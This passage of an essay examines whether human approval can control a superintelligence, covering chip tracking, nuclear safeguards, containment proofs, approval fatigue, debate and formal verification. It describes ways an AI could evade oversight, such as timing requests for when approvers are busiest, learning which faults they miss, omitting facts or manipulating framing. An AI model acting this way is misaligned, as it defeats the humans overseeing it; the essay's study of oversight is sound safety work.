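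Finding a chip's location is the most advanced of the new functions. A trusted computer sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after $t$ seconds, the chip is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Several such computers can narrow down the area.

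The American chip industry's trade association called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips. By early December, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach a tracking requirement for exported chips to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. Nvidia had also announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to install software that can locate its processors. These measures are meant to stop smuggling to China. They would help a governor find chips, but they don't prevent a chip from running without approval.

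### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Armed forces have long required approval to use nuclear weapons, which are far more dangerous than a collider. The American two-person rule guards against one disloyal or unstable person by forbidding anyone to handle or launch a weapon alone. To stop a whole crew from acting without orders, many of the weapons have also had coded locks since the 1960s, and nobody can arm them without a code from higher command.

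Ansari compares the two-person rule with a proposal under which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed. The proposal's supporters haven't settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party failed to answer, but an approval requirement has to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

The comparison with coded locks fails in an important respect, because a warhead does not try to open its own lock. The locks were designed to stop human thieves and rogue officers, but a superintelligence might find a flaw that no human designer would. A locked warhead is also inactive, while an AI system has to be running to submit a request, so some of its chips must be unlocked before anyone approves anything. Requiring two signatures gives less protection if both signatories rely on a report that the system wrote.

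The other precedent is the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, in which inspectors compare a country's records with what they find. The agency calls the amount of missing material that matters a significant quantity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they aren't the same as the critical mass.

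Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must notice a loss. An IAEA glossary published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sets a goal of one month for material that could go directly into a bomb, three months if that material is still irradiated, as in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or a reactor. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the reasoning behind such goals, which is that detection should take about as long as converting the material into weapon parts, assuming the country has already prepared everything else.

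This reasoning works well for the collider. Construction takes years, so an inspector visiting every few months would find an unapproved tunnel long before anyone could use it. It also works for training a new model. A hidden cluster performing $10^{20}$ operations a second would complete about a quarter of a $10^{27}$-operation run in a month, so a monthly inspection would interrupt it. But if a superintelligence already exists and takes over the same cluster, it can use the chips at once, so the conversion time is close to zero and no inspection schedule is fast enough. Only a control that stops the chips from running without a licence would help.

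A significant quantity is also harder to set for computing than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a result that once took $10^{27}$ operations would take about $10^{25}$ five years later.

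Ansari lists further differences. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with a Geiger counter, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a reactor from a distance. Ansari still recommends the IAEA's general approach for chip controls, which is that a state's tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find. That may deter a government that fears being caught, but it offers much less protection against a system that expects to be beyond anyone's reach by the time the inspectors arrive.

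### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no control of this kind can work, even in principle. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

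The proof extends this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that always correctly determines whether a program $R$ with input $D$ will harm humans.
2. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where $T$ can't hurt anyone. If $T$ stops, HaltHarm does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when $T$ stops:

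$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I))=\text{true}\iff T\text{ stops on }I.$$

4. Harm could then determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligence as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a procedure, which they call Harm, that decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that the world can present it with any input, and conclude that no algorithm can compute how to contain it.

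The proof is sound, but it concerns a method that has to be right about *every* program. It doesn't rule out people establishing the truth about a particular one. One of the paper's own examples is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that this program is the five-state busy beaver.

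The definition of containment is also stricter than an approval requirement needs, because it requires a strategy that stops all harmful actions and no harmless ones. A bank that holds every payment above 10 million francs until a human signs will delay many harmless payments. But a simple program can always compare two numbers and check for a signature, without having to predict harm.

Developers can also restrict the system itself. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of steps for each answer. Checking its answer to every possible input is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, since an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. The paper therefore suggests checking each answer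 as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. An agent that repeatedly feeds its answers back to itself may never stop, but a counter can force it to stop after a set number of steps. The physicists' system could work on a proposal until its steps ran out and then remain off until somebody restarted it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that such limits would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. The theorem doesn't support this claim about usefulness. A system could do broad research on epidemics on a computer and still need human approval to buy a laboratory.

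In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no general method can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though this may be impractical. Adding a second AI system as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing the first would need the same check.

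This is a serious difficulty for a rule the system enforces on itself, because that rule has to survive every modification. It matters less for the bank's payment limit, which stays the same however much the system changes, as long as the system can't modify the bank's software or persuade the staff to ignore the limit. Mathematics neither guarantees nor rules out that condition. The theorem applies more directly to the approver, who has to judge whether the collider is harmful. No method gives the right answer for every possible plan, but the approver can refuse any plan that nobody has shown to be safe.

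## Whether approvers pay attention

The third premise of the argument is that approvers pay attention to each request. A bank that holds payments until a human signs offers little protection if the human signs everything. Much of the evidence on whether approvers pay attention comes from programmers, whose AI agents may ask them for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic later reported a figure of 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

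Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since even a perfect approver would accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. These are signs of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more and more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

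New users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share passes 40 per cent by the time they have completed 750 sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the change may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's study. Monitoring is often reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but interrupting a system is less useful after it has paid for a large project such as a collider.

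### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to see how people respond to dangerous requests. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that classifies commands as safe or dangerous, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

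Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But even if those people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the last step seems harmless on its own. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions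 approved 32.5 per cent. Those whose display connected the same facts and stated their combined effect approved 24.2 per cent, although the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

One likely reason for the gap between the two experiments is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People often miss rare targets. In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. A well-behaved superintelligence would very rarely make harmful requests, so its approvers would be more likely to miss the ones it did make.

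A reliable machine also encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation more than its record warrants. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid had relied on it instead of looking at the instruments. An approver who relies on a superintelligence's summary of a collider may likewise stop checking anything the summary leaves out.

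Warnings help only somewhat. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when the only warning was a notice at the start. One in four did when alerts interrupted the work and required a response.

Approvers who miss something usually don't know it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed all the visible checks. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Time spent is therefore a better sign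 of attention than the approver's confidence, though difficult faults also take longer to fix.

Better displays can add to approvers' false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies, each with 12 participants. The last tested a new way of showing an agent's work. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Earlier participants had often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way.

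### How supervising weakens the supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator's skill declines without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens and the job is hardest. Bainbridge also wrote that even a motivated person can't pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

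Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. Users have to do their own work while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its stated plan. As they hand over more work, they get less of the practice they need to recognise a bad step, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire that skill.

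Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. Tired approvers accept confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training rewards such summaries even if nobody intends it to. These summaries then make the next approvers less careful. An agent could also learn which faults its approvers tend to overlook. A superintelligence with a reason to avoid being refused could learn this quickly, and might submit its collider plan when the approvers were busiest.

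In a position paper with no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake's experiment gives this answer some support. Participants who often used AI agents were no better at fixing hidden faults than those who rarely did. Skill in the programming language did matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is consistent with good oversight depending on knowledge of the job.

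In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security that makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting it. For an approval requirement, this would mean that before the system gets access to large resources, someone measures how many bad requests the approvers catch.

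### Ten harmful requests in ten thousand

Attention is limited, so an approver who receives too many requests reads only some of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. Suppose that a system submits 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the approver reads one in ten at random and signs the rest. If $H$ is the number of harmful requests submitted, $r$ the share of requests the approver reads and $c$ the share of harmful ones they catch among those they read, the average number stopped is

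$$H \times r \times c.$$

With $c$ at 80 per cent, this is $10\times0.1\times0.8=0.8$.

Now suppose a higher trigger cuts the number of requests to 500, of which 8 are harmful, and the approver reads all 500. The average number of harmful requests stopped rises to $8\times1\times0.8=6.4$. The approver reads half as many requests as before and stops eight times as many harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Requests read | Harmful ones among them | Stopped |
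|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, one in ten read, 80% caught | 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 500 requests, all read, 80% caught | 500 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 500 requests, all read, 13.6% caught | 500 | 8 | 1.1 |

The two harmful requests below the higher trigger now go ahead without review. The spot-checker had only an 8 per cent chance of stopping each, so the loss is smaller than it sounds, even if one of them needs few resources and is deadly.

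The 80 per cent figure is the assumption that matters most. It is slightly higher than the best group in Hossain's experiment achieved, and the conditions there favoured vigilance. An approver who did no better than Anthropic's testers would read all 500 requests and let about seven of the eight harmful ones through. Raising the trigger gives approvers time to pay attention, but other measures may be needed to ensure that they do.

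### Which remedies researchers have tested

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

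One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven bad ones. A second group reviewed only ten, including all seven bad ones, after an AI model let eight ordinary actions through. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the bad actions, so reviewing fewer ordinary actions brought no visible gain. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Their approval prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the bad actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted about a bad action, they approved it two times in three.

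The comparison isn't perfect, because the third group's own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group. The whole day also took little more than two minutes of people's attention, hardly long enough to tire them. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that volume matters, because its testers' refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent as the prompts accumulated. The two experiments suggest that too many requests can reduce attention, but that cutting their number doesn't necessarily restore it.

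*Planted test cases.* Airports project images of imaginary weapons onto scans of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach with agents, planting known errors and giving approvers who miss them a break or more training. Dissanayake's study comes close to testing whether this keeps people alert, because some of the agent's faults were obvious and made a visible check fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The benefit of seeing an obvious fault may fade quickly, but the second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

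Planted cases also measure performance, but a few of them give only a rough estimate. An approver who catches ten out of ten could still be missing as many as 26 per cent of such cases, because someone with that miss rate has a 5 per cent chance of catching all ten ($0.74^{10}\approx0.05$).

*Second reviewers.* If two people each catch 80 per cent of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent, so together they would stop an average of 7.7 of the eight harmful requests in the example. Independence is hard to achieve. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer failed to report. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the computer's wrong advice, but they still missed what it left out. Reviewers could miss the drained lake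 in the same way if the request for the collider didn't mention it.

Human approvers and automated checks can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's automated check let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and human testers had refused only six of those. If the human and machine errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

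Human reviewers did far better in *VerificAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that stores lessons for later use. Researchers tried to plant 60 harmful instructions in the agent's memory. Two automated filters missed 13 of them, and human reviewers removed all 13. Some were blatant, such as an instruction never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. People may be good final reviewers when automated filters leave them only a few obvious cases.

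*Stating reasons.* The approval process could also make approvers think before they sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having approvers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The researchers draw these ideas from earlier research on decision-making but don't test them on people approving agents' actions. They note early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much.

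Careful review is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by a software executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running one bank's AI customer-service agent. A company in that position has a strong incentive to let its reviewers hurry.

### One enormous request

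A request for a 15-billion-franc collider might come once in a decade, so the approvers wouldn't tire of such requests. People also seem to engage more with large decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission prompts. Some of those users may have preferred another approach, so the figure is better evidence of engagement than of skill at spotting danger. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise varied their oversight with the risk and importance of the task, although trust and time pressure affected it too.

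High stakes don't guarantee attention. Li's participants rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine, yet only 7.3 per cent of those who did it noticed that something was wrong with the agent. Across all the tasks, though, people tended to notice more when they rated the consequences as more severe.

Approvers also lose more skill when requests are rare. Someone who judges one collider every ten years gets almost no practice, and the superintelligence may have taken over the design work that once taught physicists how to judge one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For the collider, this could mean paying a group of physicists and engineers to keep designing accelerators themselves, even if the system's designs were always better.

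A single huge request can also have the same problem as the ten thousand small ones. If the collider plan contains 10,000 statements about rock, water, magnets and costs, and ten of them conceal something harmful, an approver who reads one in ten will find 0.8 on average. But a large project can afford many more readers. Two hundred reviewers at 1,000 francs a day for a year of 220 working days would cost 44 million francs, or about 0.3 per cent of the collider's price. Some would have to compare sections across the whole plan, because a harm may be noticeable only when two sections are read together, as with the invoices sent to the auditor.

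The reviewers could test themselves by having an independent group plant errors in their copies of the plan. Suppose the group inserts 20 false statements, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 6 real errors. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60 per cent of both, so the plan contained about ten real errors and about four remain. That estimate would give the approvers a reason to keep looking before they signed. But it depends on the planted errors being as subtle as the real ones, and a superintelligence might make or hide errors that no human would think to plant.

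## Whether approvers can judge what they are shown

Suppose the approvers read every page of the collider request and nobody hurries them. They may still be unable to judge it, because the system that wrote it knows far more than they do. This can happen in three ways:

- *Incomprehension.* The request is true and complete, but the approvers can't follow it. The argument that existing data can't settle the physicists' question might take 4,000 pages of new mathematics.
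- *Omission.* The approvers understand every sentence, but the request leaves out something that would change their minds, such as the lake that the cooling system would drain.
- *Manipulation.* The system has chosen the facts, their order and the wording because they make approval likely. Every statement may still be true.

Approvers who can't follow a request usually know it, so they can ask for help or refuse. A request that omits important facts or manipulates approvers is more dangerous because it can leave them feeling well informed. Even a well-intentioned system can make such a request if it misjudges what people care about or picks up persuasive habits in training.

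### What approvers can check without the physics

Much of the request concerns ordinary engineering. An electrical engineer can compare the machine's power needs with the grid connection it would get, and a geologist can check whether the route crosses an aquifer. Simple arithmetic can also expose gaps. A tunnel 90.7 kilometres long and 6 metres wide has a volume of about 2.6 million cubic metres. At 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, digging it would produce about 6.4 million tonnes of rock, but CERN's project would produce some 16 million tonnes. Shafts, caverns, side tunnels and a wider bore can explain a difference like that, but the approvers should ask to see drawings of them all, because rock from an undeclared hall would also be included in the total.

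To check reversibility, the approvers can have an independent contractor estimate the cost of undoing the project at each stage. Identifying other uses of the machine takes more imagination but little knowledge of particle physics. For example, the detectors need a large data centre, which could also run more copies of the system, and an intense enough proton beam can produce neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium. The approvers could limit the number of chips and ban uranium from the site, and inspectors could enforce both conditions.

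Approvers still couldn't answer two important questions. One is whether the experiment is needed at all, since only someone who understands the theory and the existing data can tell whether an analysis using fewer resources would do. The other is what the result would make possible. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium, using equipment that fitted on a table. An approver checking energy, materials and location would have had no reason to object, yet the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later. A superintelligence might foresee what a new theory of the forces would let people build. The approvers could ask it, but they couldn't work out the answer from the plans for the machine.

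### Checking a plan and devising one

A common reply is that checking a solution is easier than finding it, so approvers don't need to be able to design a collider in order to judge one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that a powerful AI would find a mathematical proof that another system is safe, and a verifier of perhaps a few hundred lines of code would check it. People would have to understand only the verifier and the specification of what the proof must establish. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, the judge of a debate between AI systems can decide correctly after inspecting very few bits of the transcript, even for complex questions.

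Physicists have already used an easily checked argument about a collider. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists pointed to cosmic rays. A proton of very high energy $E$ that hits a stationary proton of mass $m$ produces a collision energy of about

$$\sqrt{2Emc^2}.$$

The most energetic cosmic ray on record had an energy of about $3\times10^{20}$ electronvolts. If it was a proton, its collision energy was about $7.5\times10^{14}$ electronvolts, over seven times what CERN's proposed proton collider would reach. Such collisions have been happening in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

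An approver can follow this without knowing what the collider might discover, but the argument has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists addressed this in 2008 by studying dense stars, which would have stopped even the fast products and yet have survived. An approver who had checked only the first argument would have been satisfied too early. Neither argument covers a machine that reaches the Planck energy, which is more than ten trillion times the energy of the cosmic-ray collision.

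Some claims are also harder to check than others. Someone can show that a cheaper experiment exists by describing one, but to show that none exists, they must rule out every experiment anyone might think of. The collider request depends on the claims that no analysis of existing data would settle the question and that the plan has no serious side effects beyond those it lists. Approvers can't confirm these negative claims by reading the request, but a single counterexample would refute either one, which is a strong reason to have other people and AI systems look for counterexamples.

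### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI systems keep stronger ones in check. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let weaker judges, often helped by AI, assess the work of stronger systems. The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where an overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

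$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Each model had separate ratings as overseer and opponent in each game, and a general rating based on which models' answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points in the general rating means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

The researchers then calculated the chance that oversight would succeed across that gap. They allowed oversight to happen in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they chose the number of steps that worked best.

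| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even the best rate is not reassuring, because a coin toss would pick the right side in half of single debates, although it would do worse across a chain of several debates, where every step has to succeed.

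The games also differ in who gains from greater capability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved quickly as they became more capable, while overseers hardly improved. That game resembles the collider request most closely, since a plan with an undeclared use is much like a program with a hidden function. However, the stronger attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. The Wargames models were only playing a role, so their results are little evidence of whether they could really escape. The overseers were also AI models, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a panel of officials. But a superintelligence could be much more than 400 points ahead of any panel.

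### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker AI system chooses between them. For the collider, one system would defend the plan and another would attack it. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

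One version nearly makes that hope precise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues for checking a long calculation. One debater states its result step by step, and a cross-examiner can stop the debater at any step the cross-examiner disputes. The judge then settles only that step. If a groundwater forecast takes a million steps and the cross-examiner finds an error at step 412,000, the approvers need to examine only that step. In theory, judges could therefore oversee calculations far too long to perform themselves.

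Cross-examination works only if the cross-examiner can find the bad step. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the flaw. The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues do not model. And there is no agreed way to settle some disputed steps, such as how much the physicists' answer is worth compared with a city's water.

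Experiments with human judges give debate moderate support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Roughly half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among participants who read a debate. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, among those who read a single AI adviser's case for one answer, which might be wrong. A request written only by the system requesting the collider is much more like the single adviser's case than like a debate.

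Panels did better than individuals. When the researchers combined several people's judgments after a debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate first did not raise accuracy further. A panel that is wrong about a third of the time is still a poor guide to a 15-billion-franc decision, though these panels' members had read only a few hundred words.

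Debate between AIs doesn't remove the advantage of clever rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique such as jargon, a logical fallacy or unnecessary length. Judgments shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a superintelligence could test its arguments on far better models of its approvers than these AI judges.

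Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model judging its answers. Without an opponent, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. But with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. Limits of up to 150 words solved that problem but prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

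### Critics and independent assessors

A single critique may help a weak judge almost as much as a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker AI judges to classify stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems as right or wrong. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

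The critic helped when it was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objection as one more opinion. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that criticism of the collider would be more useful if the approvers could check it. They could check the claim that the plan draws more water each summer than flows into the lake by comparing two numbers, whereas "the environmental section is inadequate" gives them only an opinion.

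A critic that understands a superintelligence's plan well enough to find its subtle flaws may itself be a superintelligence, so the approvers need a reason to trust it. A weaker critic may be easier to trust but may miss those flaws. The approvers can use both, provided they check the strong critic's claims before accepting them.

Approvers could also give independent systems the physicists' original question without showing them the collider plan. If one of them finds the answer in existing data, the plan was unnecessary. If they all propose a collider, the case for it is stronger, though less so if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Carro and colleagues also found that when copies of one model deliberated as a panel of judges, those in the minority switched away from correct answers more often than from wrong ones. The reverse was true on panels of different models.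 Approvers should therefore use systems from different developers and collect their assessments before any system sees another's.

### Proofs checked against a model of the world

Formal certificates are meant to avoid reliance on anyone's opinion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components: a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on a probability. For the collider, the specification might be that the chance of lowering any listed well by more than a metre is below 1 in 10,000. The system would supply a proof, and the verifier would check it against a model of the rock and water along the route.

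This is the best remedy when approvers can't understand what they are shown, because they never have to follow the proof. But they still have to judge the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a fault in the rock, the wells can run dry even though the proof is flawless. If the specification covers wells but not helium, the certificate doesn't cover the effect on the hospitals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to include every possible effect that bears on the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such models "remain challenging to construct".

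*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours are complex enough. It recommends that each case come with its own proof. Approvers who insisted on a certificate would still have to refuse some safe plans because nobody could certify them.

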